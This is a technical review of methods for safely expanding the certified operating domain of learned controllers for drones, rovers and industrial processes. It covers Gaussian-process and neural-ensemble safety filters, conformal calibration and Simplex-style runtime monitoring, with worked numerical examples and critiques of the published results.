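Each plan must be safe under every f inside the error bound, and under at least one such f it must pass through a state where the model is uncertain. If the drone stays close to the path predicted by that f, it arrives near the uncertain state and measures there. If it strays further than noise and a small model error could explain, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the actual path, where the drone has just collected data.

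The argument works only if the planner aims for states where the uncertainty is high enough. The threshold is

ε_c + L_w × (1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)) × (ε_c + noise limit)

Here ε_c is the smallest uncertainty at which a measurement is worth taking, and H is the number of steps in the plan. L bounds how much nearby states can move apart in each step, and L_w bounds how fast the uncertainty can change from state to state.

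With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, ε_c = 0.01 and noise of up to 0.1, the threshold is 0.19 for plans of 10 steps and 0.64 for plans of 20. Without noise, the engineers could bring it as close to zero as they liked by lowering ε_c. With this noise it can't fall below 0.16 for the shorter plans or 0.57 for the longer ones. Noise therefore limits how precisely this method is guaranteed to learn, as well as how far the domain can extend. (The drone may learn more than that in practice, since repeated measurements still average out.)

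Exploration ends when no safe plan leads to a state above the threshold. The theorem guarantees that this happens after finitely many rounds and that the system stays within its limits throughout. It also guarantees that the planner can then find a counterpart to every safe manoeuvre that keeps a margin from the limits, ends in the known safe set, and can be changed gradually into an already certified manoeuvre, with every version in between also safe. Unlike earlier methods with similar guarantees, this one does not require anyone to carry the drone back to its starting point between experiments.

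### Exploring only as far as the task requires

Mapping the whole domain is wasteful if the task needs only part of it. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, consider tasks that are too uncertain to attempt at first, such as moving a payload of unknown mass on a free-flying spacecraft. Their model of the motion keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart:

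next state = known part + unknown part(ξ) + noise

The parameters ξ, such as the mass, stay fixed during a run, while the noise changes at every step. The robot looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely under every value of ξ that is still plausible. If it finds none, it performs a safe manoeuvre that reduces the uncertainty, then tries again. In the interval example, a task at x = 1.6 becomes possible after the third round, when the edge reaches 1.656, and the robot can then stop exploring.

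Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies all its constraints at all times. The guarantee holds even though the task's duration isn't known in advance, and even if the goal turns out to be unreachable. They criticise a similar method for replacing the unknown parameters with values that drift randomly over time, because this ignores how a fixed parameter links the errors at different steps. The same mistake made the predicted spread of the hovering drone too small.

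The method relies on a neural network trained beforehand on many related systems, rather than on a limit on how fast f can change. Only the network's last layer adapts during operation. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the training systems represent the real one. If none of them carried a sloshing liquid, for example, the network may be unable to describe a system that does. Lew and colleagues state this as two assumptions that engineers can check before deployment. They tested the method in simulation and on a platform that imitates a spacecraft moving in two dimensions.

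Prajapat and colleagues also have a task-driven version of their method, called SageDynX. It compares the best performance the drone can already guarantee with the best that any plausible f would allow. When the two are close, more exploration could bring little benefit, so the drone stops exploring.

In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone with six state variables, which had to trace a heart shape despite unknown aerodynamic forces, and a racing car with four. One comparison method did not learn, and another explored for a fixed period before starting the task, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Over ten runs of each, SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth of that of the other methods. Computing one sequence of commands for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor with a graphics card, so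 the method seems fast enough for a real vehicle. However, the theorem for SageDynX assumes that the engineers already know the dynamics accurately inside the initial safe set, and that this set is large enough to contain a place to retreat to.

### Expanding when every step is random

A rover on sand may slide into the square next to the one it was aiming for. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend SafeMDP's loop to such movements, assuming that the probabilities of each slide are known but the safety of each square is not. Two of its conditions become stricter:

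- *Return*: from a new square, the rover must be able to get back to the safe set with probability 1, and no slide on the way may take it out of the certified squares. It doesn't have to succeed at the first attempt. If it always has some chance of getting closer and no chance of leaving, it gets back eventually.
- *Arrival*: when the rover sets out for a new square, every square it could slide into must also be safe and allow a return.

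Suppose a command moves the rover forward nine times out of ten and to the left otherwise. The square ahead may be safe, but the rover can't use this command until the square on the left is certified too. Random motion therefore slows expansion even if the model of that motion is exact.

These conditions work on a map with finitely many squares. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues assume noise that follows a bell curve, so no command is certain to keep the rover in any bounded region. They drop the return condition in that version, so the robot may get stuck and never finish its task, though it is still meant to avoid unsafe states at every step. They tested the approach in simulation and on a robot arm handling unknown objects.

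The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) doesn't assume that the probabilities are known. It expands a set of safe *controls*, each a whole plan of commands, instead of a set of states. It runs a control many times from the same starting conditions and estimates how likely the system is to be within its limits at each moment and how likely it is to end where engineers can reset it. It then extends these estimates to similar controls, subtracts a margin for model uncertainty, and picks the most uncertain control for which both probabilities are still high enough.

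Repeating a control many times separates model uncertainty from randomness directly, but it requires a lot of data. For very smooth systems, the theorem requires the number of controls N to grow as 1/η³, where η is the uncertainty at which exploration may stop, and each control to be run about N³ times. Halving η therefore requires eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tried 1,000 controls in their simulation and estimated the probabilities from 200 runs, whereas the theorem, ignoring constants, would require about a billion runs per control.

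The safety requirement is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each moment separately. If each of ten runs leaves the limits during a different tenth of the flight, nine of the ten are within the limits at any given moment, so a 90 per cent requirement would be met even though every run failed. Lew and colleagues' guarantee would exclude this case because it covers all moments together.

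The simulation shows how a strict requirement restricts learning. A vehicle moved in a square area with strong random disturbances in one part of it. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted safety probabilities over 1,000 controls:

| Required probability of safety and of reset | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.701 |
| 70% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.374 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

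An error of 0.701 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the strictest version had learned almost nothing about most controls. That doesn't make it unsafe, since it would not certify controls it had learned so little about. Brogat-Motte and colleagues observed that exploration can slow down or stop at controls close to the required probability, because the method has to estimate them very precisely before it can move past them. They did not analyse how large the final set is.

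### A test from process control

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour et al., 2026) applies expansion to industrial processes. It starts from the linear model that process engineers usually have, which is accurate near the normal operating point, and uses a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics that this model misses. A state is certified if some permitted command makes a Lyapunov function decrease even with the worst model error. The controller explores towards targets near the edge of the certified set.

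On a simulated system with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent over 12 rounds, and the system never broke its limits. The individual rounds are more informative than the total:

| Round | Certified states on the grid | Typical prediction error | Outcomes inside the 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,993 | 1.113 | 37% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 1.113 | 37% |
| 4 | 4,958 | 0.233 | 100% |
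| 12 | 5,098 | 0.029 | 100% |

In the first three rounds, the error band that should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained 37 per cent, so the certificates had no sound basis. No violations occurred, but this was partly due to luck or remaining conservatism elsewhere in the method. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on calibrated uncertainty estimates and recommend regular checks.

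Almost all the growth came in round 4, when the model improved sharply. The prediction error then fell by another 87 per cent, but the set grew by only 3 per cent. By then, model error was probably no longer limiting growth. The force available to the controller, the shape of the Lyapunov function or the limits themselves are more likely constraints, and more data would not change any of them.

The other test was a simulation of three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45 and 87 per cent. Without the safety condition, the third tank briefly fell to 44.8 per cent while the controller was aiming for 45.2. With the condition, the levels stayed within the band over about 2,000 seconds of exploration. The first certified range for the third tank starts at 0.114 metres, below the stated minimum of 0.12 metres, so the certificate or the reported figures must contain an error.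 Tonini and colleagues say that the certified region for the tanks grew too, but they give no figure.

For the tanks, the exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query, far too long for a controller that acts once a second. A faster approximation took 0.03 seconds, but for the second tank its 95 per cent band contained only about 83 per cent of outcomes. An explorer that relies on such a band may expand into unsafe states.

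### Growth without new data

When a certificate leaves out safe states because its proof is crude, engineers can enlarge the domain by refining the proof, without collecting more data. For example, suppose the error in d is 0.05 everywhere up to 1.75, except near x = 0.5, where a gap in the data leaves it at 0.3. A certificate that applies the largest error everywhere gives a limit of 2 − 5 × 0.3, or 0.5. A certificate that uses the error at each state gives a limit of 1.75, which makes the certified interval three and a half times as long. At x = 0.5 the controller has force to spare, so even an error of 0.3 can't push the state beyond 0.5.

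Using a finer grid for the Lyapunov test or the smaller β of Oh and colleagues also enlarges the domain without new data. Both take less effort and are safer than flying closer to the edge of the domain, so it makes sense to try them first.

Changing the controller can also enlarge the certified domain. Suppose a learned controller pushes back with a force of 0.3 at x = 1, where the model error is 0.05. The worst next state is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.05, so the interval up to 1.0 fails verification. The engineers can see from the failed check that the problem is at x = 1. If they retrain the controller to push with 0.4 there, the worst next state is 0.95 and that edge passes. They must then verify the whole interval again, because retraining may have changed the controller's behaviour at other states.

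Engineers can repeat this as often as they like if the error bound holds for every state and command at once, because the bound describes the drone and stays valid whichever controller they try. If they instead verify each controller by testing it on the same recorded or simulated runs, each extra attempt raises the chance that a bad controller will pass. For example, if they try 100 bad controllers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. They would need fresh runs for the final check, or a stricter test that allows for the number of attempts.

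### Gaps that safe data cannot cross

Even exact knowledge of every certified state may not be enough to reach a larger safe interval. Suppose that a fan in the example system pushes outwards with a force of 0.3 wherever |x| is between 1.2 and 1.3, and that there is no other unknown force. An interval that ends at 1.25 is not invariant, because the worst next state from there is 1.4. An interval that ends at 2.0 is invariant, because it includes 1.4, where there is no fan and the controller can bring the state back.

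Although a limit of 2.0 would be safe, the engineers can't discover this by expanding the domain in small steps. They can certify states up to the fan, but from inside the certified domain they can't tell where the fan ends. If it continued outwards, the system could not return from 1.25, so they aren't allowed to test that state and the domain stays at 1.2.

This is why Prajapat and colleagues restrict their guarantee to manoeuvres connected to those already certified. To cross a gap, engineers need knowledge from another source, such as a map of the fans, or a second initial safe set on the other side. A better exploration rule or more data from inside the current domain would not help.

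### Why many state variables slow everything down

Expansion can also stall because the data run out long before the true limit. Prajapat and colleagues derive a minimum number of measurements that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, to guarantee near-optimal control to within a tolerance ε. For a Matérn kernel, it grows in proportion to

(σ²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(n/ν)

where σ describes the size of the noise, n is the number of state variables and ν the smoothness of f. For the smoother kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the second factor is ln(B/ε)^(n/2). In both cases, doubling the noise quadruples the minimum. The table shows how many times higher the minimum becomes when engineers halve the tolerance, with ν = 2.5 for the Matérn kernel and B/ε rising from 100 to 200 for the smoother one:

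| State variables | Matérn kernel | Smoother kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 21 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 111 | 9.3 |

Smoothness matters so much because each measurement of a smooth function gives information about a wider area. But engineers have to assume how smooth the function is in advance. If they choose the smoother kernel for a drone whose behaviour changes abruptly near the ground, they will need less data but may certify unsafe states.

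The figures are for the worst case, in which f could be almost any function the kernel allows. Engineers can avoid many of the measurements if they know the physics well enough to narrow down what is unknown. If the parcel's mass is the only thing missing from the delivery drone's model, measurements at low speed give an estimate of the mass that applies at every speed, however many state variables the model has. The certified domain can then grow in a single step to almost the size that the gusts and the motors allow, without the drone flying to its edge.

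## Do the methods carry over to neural network models of complex systems?

Neural network models let safety filters handle larger systems, but most of the guarantees do not carry over. In simulation, a drone with twelve state variables broke its limits less often under one such filter than under an earlier one. The theory behind the newer filter assumes that when several networks agree, their shared prediction is accurate. This assumption has only limited evidence behind it and is false in some known cases.

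### Why engineers turn to neural networks

An exact Gaussian process needs a covariance for every pair of measurements. A drone simulation described below starts with 65,536 measurements, so the covariance table would have 4.3 billion entries and take up about 34 gigabytes. Grid methods also scale poorly. In practice, engineers can solve the game against the worst disturbance on a full grid only up to about five state variables, according to *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2026).

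A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so a prediction takes the same time whether the network learned from a thousand measurements or a million. It can also find structure in the data. For example, it may learn that a drone's sideways acceleration depends on its tilt and not its position, and then use measurements from one end of a room to make predictions at the other.

Engineers who replace a Gaussian process with a probabilistic ensemble of neural networks can no longer use the theorem that turns the Gaussian process's standard deviation into an error bound. No general theorem limits how wrong the networks' predictions can be when they agree.

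### A certainty score between 0 and 1

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, deal with this by keeping the system out of places where the networks disagree. Their filter, UPSi, is a predictive safety filter whose model is a probabilistic ensemble. For a single state variable, it combines the networks' predicted means μ and noise variances s² as follows:

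noise variance = 1 / average of (1/s²)

combined prediction = noise variance × average of (μ/s²)

model variance = average of (μ − combined prediction)²

certainty score = noise variance / (noise variance + model variance)

The score is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise. The *certain set* contains every state and command whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

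Take the three networks from the earlier example, which predicted the drone's next speed with noise variances of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05:

| | Before more flights | After more flights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted speeds, m/s | 9.6, 9.8, 10.0 | 9.79, 9.80, 9.81 |
| Noise variance | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Combined prediction, m/s | 9.77 | 9.80 |
| Model variance | 0.028 | 0.00007 |
| Certainty score | 0.58 | 0.998 |

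With a threshold of 0.9, UPSi would not plan through this state before the extra flights, but would do so afterwards.

The averages give more weight to networks that predict less noise, so the noise variance is 0.038 rather than 0.04. This is safe if no network underestimates the noise, because the weighted average then can't fall below the true value. If one network does underestimate it, that network lowers the estimate more than it would in an ordinary average.

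The score can let large model errors pass in two ways. First, it measures model error relative to noise, so a threshold of 0.9 allows the model's standard deviation to be up to a third of the noise's. The filter therefore tolerates a larger model error in gusty air than in calm air. Second, UPSi averages the score over all of a system's state variables. If eleven of a drone's twelve variables score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.92, which passes even though the model has learned almost nothing about one variable.

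### A tube that spreads only the noise

Inside the certain set, UPSi treats the combined prediction as correct and lets only the noise widen the tube of reachable states. The tube is a chain of ellipsoids, each large enough to hold three things added together:

- the previous ellipsoid, carried forward by the model
- the largest noise that can act in one step
- the error from approximating curved dynamics by a straight line

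The filter then looks for the command closest to the learned controller's choice for which the whole tube stays within the limits and the certain set, and ends in the terminal set.

This makes the tube narrower than the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues, which also had to cover the worst model error at every step. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their tube contains every state the real system can reach if no network underestimates the noise in the certain set and the combined prediction has negligible error there. The proof also requires known limits on the noise and on how quickly the dynamics and the noise can change from state to state.

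"Negligible" is a strong requirement, because the score allows some disagreement that the tube leaves out. Suppose the hovering drone from the earlier example has a constant bias whose standard deviation is a third of the noise's, the most that a threshold of 0.9 allows. The bias builds up faster than the noise, so their spreads are equal after nine steps. With the largest bias that a threshold of 0.7 allows, they are equal after just over two steps. UPSi planned 9 to 15 steps ahead in its tests.

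Frauenknecht and colleagues also show how to prove that a safe plan will always exist if one exists at the start. The proof requires further assumptions, including that each round of training improves the noise estimate everywhere in the certain set and never shrinks the set. This assumption is difficult to guarantee with neural networks, because retraining on new data can make predictions worse in places the new data do not cover.

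### How the terminal set grows

UPSi needs an initial controller that keeps the system inside a small terminal set. Data from that controller train the first ensemble, which has to be certain throughout the set.

UPSi then enlarges the terminal set using the filter's own plans. If the drone has a verified plan to brake from 3 m/s to hovering, every state along that plan has a safe route into the terminal set, so UPSi can add those states to the set. A later plan may end at 3 m/s instead of at hovering, which lets the drone start from higher speeds. The reasoning is sound as long as the model never becomes less accurate, because the old plans must remain valid.

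A set built from thousands of ellipsoids is too complicated for the planner, so the working version instead stores the starting states of successful plans, removes outliers and encloses the rest in a convex shape. This shape can include states that nobody has verified. For example, if a drone had safe plans starting on either side of a pillar, a convex shape around those starting positions would include the pillar.

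### How UPSi performed

The team first tested the tube on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth. They trained five networks on 30,000 simulated runs, then predicted the tube from one starting state and simulated the system 100,000 times from that state. Every run stayed inside the tube. But the team supplied the noise limit and the smoothness constants, and assumed the model was in its certain set. The test therefore supports the mathematics of the tube but does not show that the certainty score can detect a bad model.

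They then combined a simplified UPSi with a standard learning algorithm and compared it with XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty requirement. Each system had eight training runs with different random seeds. UPSi broke the limits less often than XMPSC during training, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and the final controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. UPSi also failed to find a plan less often:

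| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Certainty threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Steps with no plan found, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no plan found, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Seconds per command, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10.0–25.8 |

The drone had to climb from 0.5 metres to 1 metre while keeping its roll and pitch within 10 degrees. The team used no hardware, and the filter takes at least 10 seconds per command, which is far too slow for a real drone.

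Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications void the formal guarantee. The planner checks certainty only along the centre of the tube, and it penalises broken limits instead of forbidding them. It also adds up the variances of the noise, which treats gusts as partly cancelling, whereas the theorem assumes the worst gust at every step. Adding variances would make the hovering drone's tube a third as wide after nine steps.

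The team chose the noise limit by trial and error. For the pendulum, the tube extends 1.55 standard deviations in each variable, which covers 88 per cent of a bell curve. For the drone, it extends 3.2, which covers 99.9 per cent for roll or pitch alone.

When the simplified filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of its last one. If its searches keep failing until that plan runs out, it applies the learned controller's command unchecked and no longer protects the system. It does not switch to the original backup controller because that controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

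### Learning the filter as well as the model

UPSi is slow because it solves a planning problem at every step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does most of this computation beforehand by training another network to act as the filter. "Dyna-style" means that the network trains mainly in runs simulated by the learned model, where a crash does no damage.

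In each state, the filter network divides commands into permitted and forbidden ones, and the system applies the permitted command closest to the learned controller's choice. With a single control input scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the filter network needs to output only one number, u. Its sign determines which end of the range is forbidden, and 1 − |u| is the share of the range that is permitted. For the drone with the unweighed parcel, cutting the maximum thrust from 5 newtons to 3.2 leaves 82 per cent of the range permitted, so u is −0.18. With more control inputs, u is a list of numbers that sets the direction and position of a flat boundary between permitted and forbidden commands.

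The filter network receives one point for every simulated step in which the system is safe and in a region where the model's uncertainty is low. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves that region, the run ends with a large penalty, so unfamiliar states are penalized like crashes. A smaller penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary. The simulated runs include random noise, and because that noise is unbounded, the filter is trained to keep the system safe with high probability for a limited time.

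Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Fit the dynamics model to all the data so far.
2. Train the filter in the model until it passes an evaluation.
3. Train the controller with the filter in place, and collect data from the real environment.
4. Start again with the larger dataset, which makes more states certain and the filter less restrictive.

Eisele and colleagues prove that the expected score sets a lower limit on the average time to failure. If later points are discounted by 1 per cent per step, the expected score lies between −100 for an immediate failure and 100 for no failure. A score of 90 then implies an average of at least 298 steps before failure. The limit holds only for the model used in training, and only if the expected score is correct. They state that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain region, which they check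 by experiment.

In simulations of a cart-pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods, and the controllers performed as well or better. Learning the filter is an advantage for the walking robot because methods that compute a safety value at every state are impractical for a system that complex. But a learned filter gives engineers only a boundary between commands, whereas a plan from UPSi shows them the predicted route to safety.

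### Adjusting how fast a robot may approach an obstacle

Kim and colleagues keep a conventional safety filter and use neural networks only to tune it. The filter is based on a *control barrier function*, here a measure h of the distance to an obstacle, and in its simplest form it requires

closing speed ≤ α × h

If the drone is 5 metres from a wall, an α of 0.5 per second allows 2.5 m/s and an α of 2 allows 10 m/s. A low α makes the drone slow, but a high one may require more braking than the motors can deliver. To keep satisfying the rule as it approaches at the maximum allowed speed, the drone must decelerate at α²h, which is 1.25 m/s² for the low value and 20 m/s² for the high one. A 1.25 kg drone with 5 newtons of thrust can decelerate at about 4 m/s².

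Earlier methods trained a network to output α directly, which leaves no way to reject a bad value. Kim and colleagues instead generate many candidate values and have an ensemble of three networks predict the risk and progress that each would lead to over the next few seconds. The two kinds of uncertainty have separate tests:

- *Model uncertainty*: if the networks disagree too much about a candidate, the system rejects it.
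- *Noise*: for each network, the system calculates the average risk over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which is the predicted mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. The most pessimistic network must still put this below a limit.

If the limit is 1 and the most pessimistic network predicts a risk of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.81 and the candidate passes, but a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it to 1.22 and the candidate fails. The system then picks the passing candidate with the best predicted progress.

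The team used conformal prediction to set the threshold for disagreement. They recorded the largest disagreement in each of 200,000 simulated runs and set the threshold so that at least 95 per cent of new runs from the same source would stay below it. Their theorem therefore limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't guarantee that the test will reject unfamiliar situations, or that the predictions it accepts are correct.

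In simulation, each method had 100 trials among obstacles. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision or with no permitted command, and the average time to reach the goal in successful trials:

| Choice of α | Wheeled robot | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s |
| Fixed, high | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s |
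| Adapted, nearest obstacles only | 11%, 23.9 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 2%, 17.0 s |
| Adapted, all visible obstacles | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s |

The full method was as safe as the low setting and much faster. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. On a simulated car among moving obstacles, the full method failed in 1 per cent of trials, compared with 84 per cent for the high setting.

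The theory shows that the robot stays safe if each chosen α really is valid until the next update, but not that a valid value will be available at that update. Kim and colleagues note that the method depends on how well the training data cover the situations the robot will meet, and that hardware would add sensing errors and delays.

### Filters that work from camera images

A robot that relies on a camera does not measure its state directly. Engineers can train networks to compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict how that list will change, then learn a safety function from those predictions. The function approximates the V of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so a positive value should mean that the robot can still avoid failure.

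UNISafe (Seo and colleagues, 2025) adds model uncertainty to such a filter before the robot is deployed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes the method as using conformal prediction to set a limit on epistemic uncertainty, then treating everything beyond that limit as a failure when learning the safety function. The robot therefore avoids unfamiliar situations as it would avoid collisions. Huriot and colleagues object that this can be too cautious, since an unfamiliar place may be harmless. Their objection is reasonable for a robot that can recover from a mistake, but weaker when a single mistake means a crash.

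Their own method, ACoFi, learns the safety function without modelling uncertainty and corrects for the function's errors during operation. At each step, the filter compares the safety value it predicted for the last command with an updated value based on the next image. It records how much the prediction overestimated safety, and uses a high percentile of these errors as a safety margin. If the predicted safety value of the learned controller's next command doesn't exceed this margin, a learned safe controller takes over.

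The filter adjusts the percentile after each prediction succeeds or misses. Suppose the target is for 10 per cent of predictions to miss the margin, and the adjustment rate is 0.05. Each miss then lowers the filter's tolerated error rate by 0.045, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes offset one miss, which steers the long-run miss rate towards 10 per cent. If the tolerated rate starts at 10 per cent, the theorem guarantees that the observed miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, the gap can be as large as 19 points.

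The theorem holds even if conditions change, which is not guaranteed for ordinary conformal prediction. But it limits only the average rate of misses. A robot that acts ten times a second could miss its margin once a second and still meet a 10 per cent target, and the misses could occur in a row. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not assume that the safe controller is actually safe.

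The comparison also relies on the learned safety function for both values. If the training data included no glass doors, the predicted and updated values may both stay high until the robot hits one, and the margin will not grow. The error score also combines model error with random motion, so either could be the cause of a larger margin. In two simulated navigation tasks, a small car and a standard safety benchmark, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike those in training.

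### Does agreement between networks mean they are right?

UPSi, the adapted barrier functions, and the learned filter of Eisele and colleagues all treat agreement between networks as a sign of accuracy. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the combined prediction is typically unbiased in the certain set if the networks are large enough, and cite tests in their earlier work. Their tube test used networks with two layers of 64 units. In the comparison with XMPSC, the layers had only 16 units each, and nobody had shown that this was enough.

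The assumption can fail when ensemble members share the same error, as they did in the ensemble of Jiménez and colleagues. In the matching drone example, the networks all predicted about 9.8 m/s when the true value was 10.1, and their noise estimate rose from 0.04 to 0.13. UPSi's certainty score for that state would be above 0.999. The shared bias raises the score because the score compares the networks' disagreement with a noise estimate that already includes the bias.

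The inflated noise estimate also widens the tube, which gives some protection. With a noise limit of 3.2 standard deviations, the theorem's tube would allow for a push of 1.15 m/s at every step. The bias and the largest true gust add up to only 0.94 m/s, so the tube would still contain the drone. The simplified tube adds variances, so if speed errors carry over from step to step, it would allow for 3.5 m/s after nine steps. The bias and an equally unlikely run of gusts could add up to 4.6 m/s, which is more than the tube allows for. Where there are no training data, the noise estimate can't reflect the bias, so neither tube offers this protection.

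The experiments give the assumption some support. UPSi outperformed XMPSC, as one would expect if avoiding disagreement prevents serious errors. But the two filters also calculate the tube and solve the planning problem differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certainty requirement.

The two versions of the adapted barrier function are evidence against it. Both used the same tests for uncertainty, but the version that considered only the nearest obstacles failed in 11 per cent of trials with the wheeled robot. Its three networks all lacked the same information about the other obstacles, so they could agree on a wrong prediction.

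Engineers could test the assumption more directly by holding back some data and measuring the prediction errors at the held-out states that pass the certainty threshold. This would reveal a shared bias in the regions the held-out data cover. Engineers could then add the measured error to the tube instead of assuming it is negligible.

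## What keeps a certificate valid in operation, and what do safety standards ask for?

A certificate stays valid only while its assumptions hold. Motors wear, loads change, sensors fail, and a system can meet conditions that its model leaves out. Engineers therefore monitor the system in operation and hand control to a backup when the measurements no longer match the certificate's assumptions. The best recent monitors guarantee a low rate of false alarms, but they miss some failures, especially fast ones. Safety standards instead call for a list of permitted operating conditions. The main aviation standard for machine learning is still a draft, and it excludes most of the controllers described so far.

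### How a valid certificate lapses

Take the example system from the earlier sections:

next x = 1.2x + u + d + w

The controller's force u is at most 0.5, the noise w at most 0.1 and the error in the estimate of d at most 0.05, so the certified interval extends to 1.75 on either side of zero. After months of use, motor wear reduces the maximum force to 0.45. At the edge, the worst next state is now 2.1 − 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 1.8, which is outside the interval. The true limit has shrunk to 1.5, but the stored certificate still allows 1.75.

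A changed load has a similar effect. If a parcel brings the delivery drone to 1.5 kg, above the 1.25 kg the certificate allows for, the drone needs about 13 metres instead of 11 to stop from 10 m/s. A sensor fault is harder to notice. If the speed sensor starts to read 0.3 m/s too low, the safety filter will let the drone fly at 10.3 m/s while every reading stays within the limit.

Engineers could have prepared for these cases just by allowing for wider ranges of force, mass and speed, because their model includes all three.

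### Conditions that the model leaves out

A model can leave out some dangers entirely. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 paper on self-driving cars by Gansch and Adee, calls this *ontological uncertainty* and defines it as complete ignorance in the model of some relevant aspect of the system. The paper uses planets as an example. If astronomers model two planets as points and the planets are really lumpy, the predictions are slightly off, and the astronomers know roughly why, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If there is a third planet that nobody has thought of, the uncertainty is ontological, because the model is wrong in a way that nobody is looking for.

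Suppose ice forms on the drone's rotors and the engineers' model has no variable for ice. A Gaussian process's variance stays as low as before, because it depends on where the engineers took measurements, and the speed and thrust command are still close to values they measured. The disagreement among an ensemble's networks doesn't increase either, because they receive the same inputs as on a warm day and so make the same predictions.

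Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct, and ontological events come as a surprise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's convention would probably count ice as epistemic, as one more thing the engineers didn't know. The remedies still differ, because engineers can plan flights to reduce an uncertainty that their model quantifies, but not to investigate something they haven't thought of.

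Gansch and Adee list four responses to uncertainty: preventing it, for example by restricting where the system operates; removing it through analysis and field observation; tolerating it with redundant sensors or networks that output uncertainty estimates; and forecasting how much remains. They favour field observation and expect tolerance to help little with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build into a system only what they already know.

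### Handing control to a backup

The usual way to act on such observations is the *Simplex architecture*. It has four parts: a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a safe controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that hands over control when the monitor detects danger. A safety filter corrects single commands, whereas Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller. The learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the proof has to cover only the simpler parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes Simplex the operating layer of its research agenda for robots and vehicles that use large AI models.

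The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the 1.25 kg drone travels 5 metres at 10 m/s before it starts to brake, so the learned controller has to stay at least 16 metres from the wall instead of 11.

The backup also depends on assumptions. Ice weakens the rotors whichever controller is using them, so a backup verified for clean rotors may fail when the drone needs it. Engineers can verify the backup for a wider range of conditions than the learned controller, but its domain will then be smaller. They can also check both the model and the state during flight, as in the quadrotor experiments.

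Zheng and colleagues also require each component that feeds the monitor to report its output as unknown or degraded when the component's assumptions fail. For example, a camera facing the sun should flag a doubtful distance to the wall instead of reporting it as a normal measurement.

### An alarm that can sound at any step

A monitor that checks a certificate many times a second has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose false-alarm rate does not rise, no matter how often engineers check or when they stop.

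It monitors a stochastic barrier function B, which limits the chance of failure as long as its average never rises from one step to the next. The monitor tests that condition during operation by placing bets against it:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ of zero or more, using only earlier measurements.
3. After the step, multiply the score by 1 + λ × (change in B).
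4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

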